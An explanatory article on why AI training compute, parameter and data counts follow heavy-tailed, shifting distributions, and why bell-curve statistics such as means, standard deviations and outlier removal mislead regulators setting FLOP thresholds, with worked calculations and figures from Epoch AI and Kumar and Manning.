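# Heavy-tailed and shifting distributions of AI compute, parameters and data, and why normal-distribution statistics mislead policy

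## What is counted, and what a bell curve assumes

AI models differ in size far more than people or houses do. The largest take billions of times more arithmetic to train than the models of 2010 did, a few of them account for most of the arithmetic that developers use, and the size of the largest models grows several-fold each year. Statisticians call a distribution with such common extremes heavy-tailed. Governments have begun to regulate AI models by size, but the usual summary statistics, such as the average and the standard deviation, work best on data with a very different distribution. Seeing where these statistics mislead requires knowing what "size" means for an AI model and which assumptions the statistics rely on.

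### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, uses a long series of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next in a text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. Training means giving the model text, comparing its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusting the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Meta's Llama 3 models have 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (Llama Team, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*).

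A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its dataset of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. At that rate, the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 are more than 10 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 80,000 years to read them.

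The token count includes repeated tokens. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model whose developer ran it 164 times over the same 61 billion tokens, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second, which looks similar, measures a chip's speed.) In *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, the research group Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP and does not adjust for the precision of the arithmetic. The Commission also counts all operations equally.

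A rule of thumb ties the three quantities together:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting what each parameter does. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the same chain to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another 4. So a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about

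6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, would need about 400 years to do that much computation at half its peak speed. Sixteen thousand of them would need nine days. For Llama 3's largest model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Llama Team reports the same figure, though they may have used the same rule.

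The rule leaves out operations that grow with the length of text the model processes at once. Kaplan and colleagues ignored these because they are a small fraction of the total when the model's layers are wide and the text is short. For the main part of Llama 3's training, they would add around 4%. The factor also varies with the model's design, from about 5 to 8 according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training.

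Sparse models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, can lead to a larger error. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the active parameters. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about thirty times too much.

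When a developer does not disclose parameters or tokens, one can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission does this for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

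### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is one order of magnitude above 10^25. Epoch AI estimates a small vision network from the University of Montreal, published in May 2010, at 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. The first model it estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Grok-3 is therefore more than eleven orders of magnitude above the 2010 network.

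An ordinary linear axis can't show such a range legibly. On a 30 cm ruler running from zero to 10^26 FLOP, a model at 10^25 would be 3 cm from the left end, a model at 10^23 would be 0.3 mm from it, and the Montreal network would be about a hundredth of an atom's width from it.

A logarithmic scale solves this by giving every factor of ten the same length. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one raises ten to get it: 2 for 100, 3 for 1,000, and 24.8 for the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP above. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the Richter scale for earthquakes works this way, so one step up means ten times the ground movement. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of training compute is the logarithm of the parameters plus the logarithm of the tokens plus 0.78, the logarithm of 6.

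People who work with training compute express even their errors as factors. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it is probably within a factor of 3 of the truth in either direction, about half an order of magnitude, and "Speculative" if it may be off by a factor of 31. Even a factor of 3 would be too large an error for a person's height, since an estimate of 180 cm could then mean anything from 60 to 540 cm.

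But a logarithmic chart hides the absolute size of each step. The step from 10^25 to 10^26 operations looks as long as the step from 10^14 to 10^15, though it takes a hundred billion times more arithmetic. The number of chips needed and the electricity bill depend on the absolute amount of arithmetic.

### Height and the normal distribution

Adult height is the textbook case of a quantity with a typical value. Suppose five men are 170, 175, 180, 186 and 194 cm tall. Their mean, the sum divided by five, is 181 cm, and their median, the middle value in order of height, is 180 cm. If the tallest man on record, whose height Newman gives as 272 cm, replaces the tallest of the five, the mean rises to almost 197 cm, which is more than the height of four of the five men, while the median stays at 180 cm.

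The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the original five men, the distances are 11, 6, 1, 5 and 13 cm, their squares average 70.4, and the standard deviation is 8.4 cm. Squaring gives distant values extra weight, so the man of 194 cm alone contributes almost half of the squared total.

Real samples look much like this. *SES-of-Origin and BMI in Youth*, a comparison of twins in Germany and Minnesota, includes a group of German men aged 23 to 24 whose mean height was 181.1 cm, with a standard deviation of 7.2 cm and a range from 155 to 200 cm.

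Heights in such a group roughly follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, its height at a value x is

f(x) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The square in the exponent makes the curve fall faster and faster away from the mean. The mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, determine the share of cases beyond any point. A table from NIST, the US standards agency, puts 95.45% of cases within two standard deviations of the mean and 99.73% within three. Half of the remaining cases are on the upper side, so about 2.3% are more than two standard deviations above the mean and about 0.13% are more than three above it. For the German men, this works out as follows.

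| Standard deviations above the mean | Height | Share of men taller than this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 cm | 16%, or 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 196 cm | 2.3%, or 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 203 cm | 0.13%, or 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 210 cm | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 217 cm | 1 in 3.5 million |

Cook, a statistics writer, gives the usual explanation for why height follows a bell curve. Many independent genetic and environmental factors each contribute to a person's height, and sums of many independent contributions tend towards a bell curve. In a toy model, everyone starts at 181 cm and tosses a coin 52 times, gaining a centimetre for each head and losing one for each tail. The resulting heights have a standard deviation of √52, or 7.2 cm, the same as for German men. Most tosses cancel out and no single toss matters much, so extreme heights are very rare. Reaching 233 cm would take 52 heads in a row, and the odds against that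 are about 4.5 quadrillion to one.

Even height follows a normal distribution only approximately. A man of 272 cm is more than twelve standard deviations above the German mean, so a normal distribution would never produce one in the history of the species. One such man did live, because a growth hormone disorder can outweigh all the small causes of height combined. The approximation still works for nearly every practical purpose, because such people are very rare and not that much taller than everyone else.

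### Four habits that bell-shaped data justify

People who work with bell-shaped data pick up four habits, all of which are sound for height. They treat the average as a typical case, expect extremes to be rare and mild, drop outliers, and use the largest value so far as a guide to the largest still to come.

Half of the German men are within 5 cm of their average height, so a manufacturer who knows only that average already knows a good deal about the customers. No individual can change the average much in a large group, either. If the 272 cm man replaced a man of average height in a group of a thousand, the average would rise by less than a millimetre. By contrast, if a thousand imaginary AI models each took 10^23 FLOP to train, replacing one with a model that took 10^26 would roughly double the average, even though the other 999 would be unchanged and none of the thousand would be near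 the new average.

The ratio of the largest value to the smallest shows how mild the extremes are. By Newman's figures, the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the population of New York was at least 150,000 times that of the smallest American town. Where extremes are mild, a public authority can safely set a threshold in standard deviations. According to Our World in Data's *Human Height*, health workers classify a child as stunted if the child is more than two standard deviations shorter than the median for their age under the World Health Organization's growth standards. About 2.3% of healthy children would fall below that threshold by chance, so in a country where 30% do, something is wrong with nutrition or health.

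Dropping outliers makes sense when an odd value is more likely to be a recording error than a real measurement. A recorded height of 1,811 cm, for example, is a misplaced decimal point. *Genetic and environmental influences on human height from infancy through adulthood* started with 311,087 measurements of twins and removed 0.1% of them as outliers or implausible values to get an approximately normal distribution. Even *The limits of normal approximation for adult height*, which studies where the bell curve fails, leaves three countries out of one analysis because their figures lay more than three standard deviations from the overall average.

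The same habit appears in work on AI. When Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how fast the largest models were growing, it left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, because together they "single-handedly warp the trend". Without them, compute at the frontier grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018; with them, the best fit was 3.3-fold. Epoch had a decent reason, since most of the compute went into simulating games, which is unusual, and it published both figures. But the two values were not recording errors. By Epoch's own estimates the systems really did use that much compute, and over five years the two growth rates lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of more than three.

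The tallest of a thousand randomly chosen German men would measure about 204 cm, and the tallest of a million about 216 cm, so a sample a thousand times larger adds only 12 cm to the maximum. The whole curve also moves little over time. Average heights worldwide have risen by around 5% in a century, according to Our World in Data. A builder who makes a doorway 210 cm high can therefore expect it to serve almost everyone for generations.

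Laws now set fixed thresholds of this kind for AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Which models exceed these thresholds, and how many, depends on the shape of the distribution of training compute.

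## What makes a distribution heavy-tailed

The most important part of that shape is the upper tail, which shows how quickly cases become rarer as values rise. Statisticians describe it with P(X > x), the share of cases above a value x. Under a bell curve, this share shrinks by a larger proportion with each standard deviation. Of the German men who are more than one standard deviation above average height, 14% are more than two above it, but of those more than three above it, only 2% are more than four above it.

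### Slower than any exponential

The boundary between light and heavy tails is the exponential distribution,

P(X > x) = exp(−λx),

where λ is a positive constant and x starts at zero. Each further step of the same length removes the same fraction of the remaining cases. Radioactive atoms behave this way, since half of those remaining decay in every half-life, however long they have already lasted.

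A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential, including those with a tiny λ. Put exactly, for every t > 0 the product

exp(tx) × P(X > x)

exceeds any bound as x grows. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018), a paper on networks in which a few nodes have very many links, defines the term through the tail in this way. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) uses an equivalent condition, that the mean of exp(tX) is infinite for every t > 0.

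A simple heavy-tailed distribution is P(X > x) = 1/x for x above 1. In this distribution, 91% of values above 10 are also above 11, and 99.9% of values above 1,000 are also above 1,001. The share of values that exceed a threshold by at least a fixed amount approaches 100% as the threshold rises.

With heavy tails, a large total also tends to come from one extreme value rather than several moderately large ones. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the example of two people picked at random. If their heights add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If their wealth adds up to $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Under a bell curve, two values more than three standard deviations above the mean are about 1,800 times as likely as one value more than six above it. With the 1/x tail, one value above 200 has a probability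 of 1 in 200, while two values above 100 have a probability of 1 in 10,000.

A distribution is subexponential if the sum of several independent values drawn from it exceeds a very large threshold almost only when the largest value exceeds that threshold by itself. Power laws and the lognormal are subexponential, and all subexponential distributions are heavy-tailed. Not everyone uses "heavy-tailed" this way. Mitzenmacher's *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* treats "heavy-tail" as another name for power laws, while Taleb avoids the term because he finds it ambiguous.

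### Skewed, lognormal, power-law and log-uniform

People often call a population skewed when a few members are much larger than the rest. The usual measure is

skewness = E[(X − μ)³] / σ³,

where E means the average over all cases. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance, so the measure is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive for one that stretches further upwards. Skew alone doesn't make a tail heavy. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, with 63% of its cases below the mean, and its tail is not heavy. Newman points out that skew is unsurprising in anything with a wide range. The United States, with 300 million people, could hold at most about 40 cities the size of New York, so most of its towns have to be small. How fast the tail falls is a separate matter, and it differs between the three distributions that people most often fit to such data.

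A quantity is **lognormal** if its logarithm follows a bell curve. With μ and σ now standing for the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the density (the height of the curve at x) is

f(x) = (1 / (xσ√(2π))) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The median is exp(μ) and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the ratio between them depends only on σ. When σ is small, the lognormal is nearly a normal distribution. The German men's heights correspond to a σ of 0.04, and a lognormal with that value puts the height three standard deviations up at 204 cm, compared with 203 cm for the normal. When σ is large, the lognormal produces extremes as large as those of many power laws. Taleb calls it neither thin-tailed nor fat-tailed because its behavior changes this much with σ.

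In a **power law**, or Pareto distribution, the tail is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest value and α sets how fast the tail falls. In an example of Taleb's, one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million and one in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling of wealth divides the number of people by four, so α is 2. The ratio is the same at every level of wealth, and Newman shows that no other distribution has this property.

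A smaller α means a heavier tail, and below certain values the mean and the standard deviation become infinite. Each order of magnitude adds 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the one below it. This factor is a tenth when α = 2, so the total converges, but it is 1 when α = 1, so the total grows without limit. The standard deviation depends on squares, for which the factor is 10^(2−α), so it is finite only if α is above 2. In general, the average of X^k is finite only if k is smaller than α. The examples below are Newman's estimates, with 1 subtracted because Newman's exponent describes the density instead of the tail.

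| α | Mean | Standard deviation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | intensity of wars (0.80), solar flares (0.83) |
| above 1, up to 2 | finite | infinite | wealth of the richest Americans (1.09), US cities (1.30) |
| above 2 | finite | finite | citations of scientific papers (2.04), sales of bestselling books (2.51) |

The solar flares on record have a finite average, but Newman explains that when a distribution's mean is infinite, this average is no guide to the next set of flares, because averages vary enormously between samples. Even a finite mean can be impractical to estimate. For a family of distributions with power-law tails, Taleb calculates how many cases it takes to estimate the mean as well as 30 cases do under a bell curve. When only the upper tail is heavy, it takes 737 cases for α = 1.5 and about 1.9 million for α = 1.25.

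Power laws also produce the 80/20 rule. If α is above 1, the top fraction p of cases holds a share p^((α−1)/α) of the total. With an α of 1.16, the top 20% of cases hold 80% of the total.

A **log-uniform** distribution has equally many cases in each order of magnitude between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. Its density and tail are

f(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a)) and P(X > x) = ln(b/x) / ln(b/a).

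A log-uniform distribution between a and b has mean (b − a) / ln(b/a) and median √(ab). Its density falls as 1/x, as a power law's would at α = 0. The area under this curve would be infinite without an upper limit, so the distribution needs b.

These distributions are hard to tell apart in data. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the density of a power law is a straight line with slope −(α + 1). Mitzenmacher shows that the density of a lognormal is a parabola on the same chart, but with a large σ it curves so little that it can look straight over several orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.5 orders of magnitude, the slope is −1 at the median, −1.19 at ten times the median and −1.39 at a hundred times, so the distribution is almost log-uniform around its median. Researchers have argued over whether incomes, file sizes and many other quantities follow a lognormal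 or a power law, in some cases since the 1950s. Taleb thinks the argument often matters little, because a lognormal with a high variance causes nearly the same practical problems as a power law.

### How the largest value grows

The largest of n independent draws tends to lie near the value that one draw in n exceeds. Newman uses this shortcut for power laws, setting (m/x)^α equal to 1/n to get x = m × n^(1/α). For a bell curve, the same reasoning gives roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). This formula runs somewhat high. For the tallest of 1,000 men, it gives a height 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the true average is 3.2. The logarithm of a lognormal variable follows a bell curve, so the largest lognormal draw is roughly exp(μ + σ√(2 ln n)).

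The table compares what happens when a sample grows from a thousand cases to a million.

| Distribution | Largest of n draws | Increase from n = 1,000 to n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (German men's heights) | about μ + σ√(2 ln n) | 6% |
| Power law, α = 2 | about m × n^(1/2) | 32-fold |
| Lognormal, spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude | about exp(μ + σ√(2 ln n)) | 270-fold |
| Power law, α = 1 | about m × n | 1,000-fold |
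| Log-uniform over five orders of magnitude | just under b | 1% |

The lognormal's results in the table support Taleb's remark about high variance. Its tail eventually becomes lighter than any power law's, but over the range in the table its maximum grows faster than that of a power law with α = 2.

Records are also broken by wider margins in a heavy-tailed distribution. Men more than four standard deviations above average height are, on average, only 4.2 above it, so a new height record exceeds the old one only narrowly. In a power law with α above 1, the values beyond any level K average α/(α − 1) times K. With α = 1.5, a value that breaks the record is therefore on average three times the old one. Taleb names a common mistake after the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that people take the largest river they have seen for the largest there is. Engineers make this mistake when they build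 a levee to the height of the worst flood on record, even though that flood itself exceeded every earlier one.

### The maximum-to-sum ratio

A simple check for heavy tails is to divide the largest value by the total:

R = max(X₁, …, Xₙ) / (X₁ + … + Xₙ).

If the mean is finite, R, the largest value's share of the total, shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The tallest of a thousand German men accounts for about 0.11% of their combined height, and the tallest of a million for about 0.0001%. In a power law with α = 1.16, making the sample a thousand times larger reduces R by a factor of only about 2.6. If α is below 1, R doesn't shrink to zero. With α = 0.8, the total averages about five times the largest value, whether the sample has a thousand cases or a billion.

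Raising every value to the power k before taking the ratio extends the same check to whether the average of X^k is finite. Taleb applies it to the kurtosis of market price changes, a measure of extremes based on their fourth powers. In 56 years of data on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, a single observation supplied 79% of the sum of fourth powers. For silver it was 94% over 46 years. An estimate of kurtosis from such data therefore mostly reflects one observation. Under a bell curve, the largest observation over a similar period should supply about 0.8% of the sum.

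The check assumes that all cases come from one unchanging distribution. If a quantity quadruples every year, with one value a year and no randomness, the latest value will always be about three quarters of the sum so far, and R will stay near 0.75 because of the trend alone. For a growing quantity such as training compute, one should therefore compute the ratio within a single year. This ratio is called the largest model share, and it is the share of the year's total compute that went into the year's largest model.

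### Five orders of magnitude, worked through (author's own calculation)

Suppose that models are log-uniform in training compute between a = 10^21 and b = 10^26 FLOP, so that ln(b/a) is 11.51. By the formulas above, the mean is b/11.51, or 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the median is b/√100,000, or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The average of the squares is b²/(2 × 11.51). Subtracting the square of the mean and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

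The mean is a poor guide to a typical model here, since it is 27 times the median and 79% of the models are below it. The standard deviation is more than twice the mean, so one standard deviation below the mean would be a negative amount of compute. About 89% of the models lie within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% under a bell curve. Taleb notes that this is typical of fat tails, where more cases lie near the centre and the few remaining ones lie much further out.

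Three standard deviations above the mean is 0.66b. About 3.7% of models, or ln(1/0.66)/11.51, lie above that point, compared with 0.13% in a normal distribution. An analyst who discards everything beyond three standard deviations would remove those models and more than a third of all the compute. Taleb objects that removing real extreme values distorts the average and loses information.

If a new model set a record at 4.6 times the old one, slightly more than a year's growth at the 4.2-fold annual pace that Epoch AI estimated for the frontier, it would lie (4.6 − 0.087)/0.19, or about 24, standard deviations above the mean. Under a bell curve, the odds against such a value would be more than 10^120 to one, so anyone who assumed a bell curve would have to conclude that the figure was a mistake.

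### An upper limit that moves

Strictly speaking, the distribution in this example is not heavy-tailed. It has no cases above b, so its tail ends up below that of any exponential. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* classifies any distribution with an upper limit as light-tailed.

By that standard, though, hardly anything in the real world is heavy-tailed. No war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive, and no developer can use more chips than exist. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) notes that epidemic death tolls look like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean, but that the true mean must be finite because the world's population limits how many people can die. Similarly, a power law that fits the observed models does not imply that anyone could train a model of unlimited size.

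But a finite standard deviation can still be very hard to estimate. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to calculate averages for quantities with a very wide but limited range. They use a logarithm to stretch the scale so that it has no upper limit, study the tail of the stretched data, and then reverse the stretching. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this method to casualties. For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties, it estimates a standard deviation of about 308 million, three times the figure calculated directly from the recorded conflicts.

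In that work, the limit is the world's population, which is known and changes slowly. If b, the upper limit on training compute, stayed fixed, the largest of a million log-uniform models would be only about 1% larger than the largest of a thousand, and the current record would be an excellent guide to future ones. But b is the most compute the best-funded developers can assemble at the time, and it rises several-fold a year. Statisticians call a distribution non-stationary if its location or shape changes over time, so that past samples don't describe the present.

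If the whole band of five orders of magnitude moves up 4.2-fold in a year, about one in eight of the next year's models will exceed every model of the year before. After three years, 37% will be above the old limit. Even a threshold set at ten times today's largest model would be passed in about 19 months. The distribution has an upper limit within any single year, but a rule meant to last several years has to cover values far beyond everything in the data, which is the same practical difficulty that heavy tails cause. "Heavy-tailed" is therefore a reasonable name for distributions that behave this way over the observed range, with or without a limit, and is used in that wider sense from here on.

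### Do logarithms solve the problem?

Taking logarithms can reduce these problems. In the example above, the base-10 logarithm of compute runs evenly from 21 to 26, with a mean and median of 23.5 and a standard deviation of 1.44. The record-breaking model is 24 standard deviations from the mean on the ordinary scale but only 2.2 on the logarithmic scale. For lognormal data, taking logarithms solves the problems completely, because the logarithms follow a normal distribution by definition. The statistical methods that work for height then work for the logarithms too.

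This reply is right for many purposes, because logarithms are the sensible way to describe a typical model or compare growth rates. But they do not help with totals in ordinary units, such as chips, money, deaths or damage. Suppose nine accidents kill one person each and a tenth kills a million. The average of the base-10 logarithms is 0.6, which corresponds to about four deaths per accident. That describes a typical accident fairly well, but multiplying it by ten gives a toll of 40 instead of 1,000,009.

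The same thing happens in a lognormal population. If the standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude, then σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, is 1.5 × 2.303, or 3.45. The mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, or about 390 times as large. Multiplying the typical model's value on a logarithmic chart by the number of models would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of about 390.

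Averaging a sample in ordinary units does not easily fix the estimate either. Half of that expected total comes from cases more than 3.45 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, and only about one case in 3,600 is that large. A sample of a thousand will usually contain none of them, so its average will usually be too low.

Taleb also warns that exponentially distributed growth rates produce sizes that follow a power law. If ln X is exponentially distributed with rate α, then P(X > x) = exp(−α ln x) = x^(−α). In a simulation of a million exponentially distributed growth rates, the rates had a kurtosis of 9 and the resulting sizes had a kurtosis of about a million. Small errors on the logarithmic scale also become large ones when converted back. If the spread in the lognormal case were 1.6 orders of magnitude instead of 1.5, a difference few charts would show, the mean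 would be about 890 times the median instead of 390.

The shape of the upper tail matters just as much. The log-uniform example has almost the same spread as this lognormal, 1.44 orders of magnitude against 1.5, but its mean is only 27 times its median because it has no cases above b. The two populations would look nearly alike in a logarithmic summary, but if they had the same median and number of models, their totals would differ by a factor of 14. Estimating a total therefore requires knowing how many models are at the very top and how large they are.

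## How training compute is spread across models

Two studies from spring 2025 estimate how many models are near the top of the compute distribution and how large those models are. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines how each year's training compute divides among that year's models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) pools fifteen years of models into a single histogram. Both teams needed the shape of the distribution to forecast how many models would exceed legal thresholds.

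Both used the Notable Models dataset, Epoch AI's collection of models that are highly cited, costly, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Kumar and Manning studied 296 models from 2017 to 2023, about 42 a year. That is a small sample for studying extremes, and only a handful of models in any year are close to the largest.

### How a year's compute divides

The largest model of 2023 was far bigger than the largest of 2017, so raw FLOP figures from different years are hard to compare. Kumar and Manning therefore express each model's size as a fraction m of that year's largest model. They then add up the compute of all models no larger than m and find that its share of the year's total roughly follows

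F(m) = m^k.

On a chart with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope k, called the gradient. The observed values of k range from 0.9 to 1.1. If k is 1, models up to half as large as the largest one account for half of the compute, and models up to a tenth as large account for a tenth. Varying k within the observed range changes these shares little.

| Share of the year's compute used by | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
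|---|---|---|---|
| models more than half the size of the largest | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| models within one order of magnitude of the largest | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| models within two orders of magnitude of the largest | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. By Kumar and Manning's figures, about 90% of that year's training compute went into models within one order of magnitude of Gemini Ultra. All the models below about 5 × 10^24 FLOP together accounted for the remaining 10%.

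A database is most likely to miss small models, but these use so little compute that omitting them hardly changes the shares. If k is 1 and the dataset contains only half of the compute that went into models trained with less than 1% as much compute as the largest, including the other half would lower the top order of magnitude's share from 90% to 89%. Omitting a model near the top would change the shares much more.

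### From compute to model counts (author's own derivation)

The allocation law describes compute, but a regulator usually wants to know the number of models. One follows from the other. Call the year's total compute T and the largest model's compute M, so that the largest model share is s = M/T. The compute in models of about size m is the slope of the curve F(m) times the total:

compute per unit of m = T × k × m^(k−1).

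A model of relative size m uses m × M of compute. Dividing by that gives the number of models per unit of m:

n(m) = (k/s) × m^(k−2).

With k = 1 this becomes n(m) = 1/(s × m), which is the density of a log-uniform distribution. The number of models between a fraction x of the largest and the largest itself is then

N(x) = ln(1/x) / s.

For x = 0.1, this is 2.3/s. Each further order of magnitude down contains another 2.3/s models, but they are a tenth as large as those in the order above, so their total compute is also a tenth as large. The top order of magnitude can therefore account for 90% of the compute without containing most of the models.

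If k isn't exactly 1, the number of models changes slowly from one order of magnitude to the next. At k = 0.9, each order of magnitude holds about 26% more models than the one above it, and at k = 1.1 about 21% fewer. In power-law notation, the density m^(k−2) corresponds to α = 1 − k, so the observed range of k puts α between −0.1 and 0.1. Wealth and city sizes, with an α above 1, have far fewer large values relative to small ones. The distribution of compute within a year has many models just below the maximum and ends there, because no developer has trained anything larger yet.

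Kumar and Manning's median forecast for each year from 2025 to 2028 is 6 to 8 new models within half an order of magnitude of the largest training run, 14 to 16 within one, and 20 to 24 within one and a half. With s = 0.16, the formula gives matching counts of 7, 14 and 22. This agreement isn't independent evidence, because their forecasting model allocates compute by the same law.

Their counts of 2023 models are a better test. There were 5 models within half an order of magnitude of the largest training run, 11 within one and 17 within one and a half. The spread was therefore nearly even, with 5 or 6 models in each half order of magnitude. Epoch AI lists 44 notable models from that year with known training compute. If the two sets are roughly the same, the 11 largest models, a quarter of the total, used about 90% of the compute.

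The level fits less well than the shape. Kumar and Manning's compute figures for 2023 imply that Gemini Ultra took about 37% of the total, and with s = 0.37 the formula gives only 6 models in the top order of magnitude, not 11. One possible reason is that Gemini Ultra appeared in December, and until then the largest known model was OpenAI's GPT-4, at less than half its size. Comparing each model with the largest at the time of its release would put more models near the top than comparing them all with Gemini Ultra.

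A smooth curve can't capture the largest model's share, because adding that model raises the running total in a single jump. When the largest model takes 37% of the year's compute, the cumulative share just below it is 63%, but m^k is already close to 100% there. The law describes the smaller models, and the largest model's share needs separate treatment.

### The share of the largest model

Kumar and Manning do treat it separately, and it varies far more than k does.

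| Year | Largest model | Largest model share | Models within one order of magnitude, if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 46% | 5 |
| 2022 | Minerva (Google) | 15% | 15 |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | about 37% | 6 |
| 2024 | not a new record | about 10% | 23 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and is not a count. In 2020, one language model used almost as much compute as all the other notable models combined. In 2024, all notable models together used about ten times as much compute as the largest one.

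Training compute stayed concentrated in large models even when the share fell from 46% to 10%, and the share rose again in 2023. With k near 1, models within one order of magnitude of the largest account for about 90% of total compute, whether there are 5 of them or 23. A low share means that more developers are training models on that scale.

The 2024 figure can be checked against Epoch AI's estimates for individual models. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, compiled in mid-2025, has 33 entries, 25 of them with a compute estimate. Fourteen of the 25 came out in 2024, ranging from Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model at 3.8 × 10^25. Their training compute adds up to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest model accounts for 12% of it. Including models below 10^25 would lower this share to around 9% if k is 1, so Kumar and Manning's 10% looks right. With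 s = 0.10, the equal-count formula predicts 13 models within a factor of 3.8 of the largest, close to the 14 on the list.

None of the 2024 models with a training compute estimate exceeded Gemini Ultra. Many developers caught up that year to the scale that one or two had reached in 2023, so many models were similar in size and the largest accounted for a small share of total compute.

Among the listed models, training compute was more concentrated in early 2025 than in 2024. xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times as much as the largest model of 2024. It accounts for 56% of the combined compute of the seven models from the first half of 2025 that have estimates. Five others from those months, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. If each took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Grok-3's share would be 43%, still several times the largest model's share in 2024. Half a year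 isn't comparable with a full one, and later models may have lowered the largest model's share. That share seems to jump when someone sets a record by a wide margin and fall while others catch up, so two or three years of data can't establish a trend.

Many of these numbers are rough. Epoch AI inferred several of them from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known size. For Claude Opus 4, the second largest on the list, Epoch gives a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3's share of the seven models' total compute is 64% at the low end of that range and 53% at the high end.

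The largest model share also does not directly measure who has the chips, which can be spread much more widely than training compute is across models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone having 10% to 15%. Much of the computing power outside these developers goes to uses such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media. The estimates cover all uses of AI chips, including research and running finished models for customers.

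### Epoch AI's histogram

Epoch AI used a longer period, 2010 to 2024, and adjusted for growth differently. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date, then took each model's residual, its distance from the line. A 10^23 FLOP model published when the line was at 10^22 has a residual of one order of magnitude, as does a 10^25 FLOP model published when the line was at 10^24. Epoch could therefore combine models from different years in one histogram. It then shifted and scaled the residuals so that the largest training run had a value of 1.

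Epoch calls the resulting distribution heavy-tailed, with a few models at the frontier and many that used far less compute. It found no clear trend in the distribution's shape over the fifteen years, so it pooled the data from all of them.

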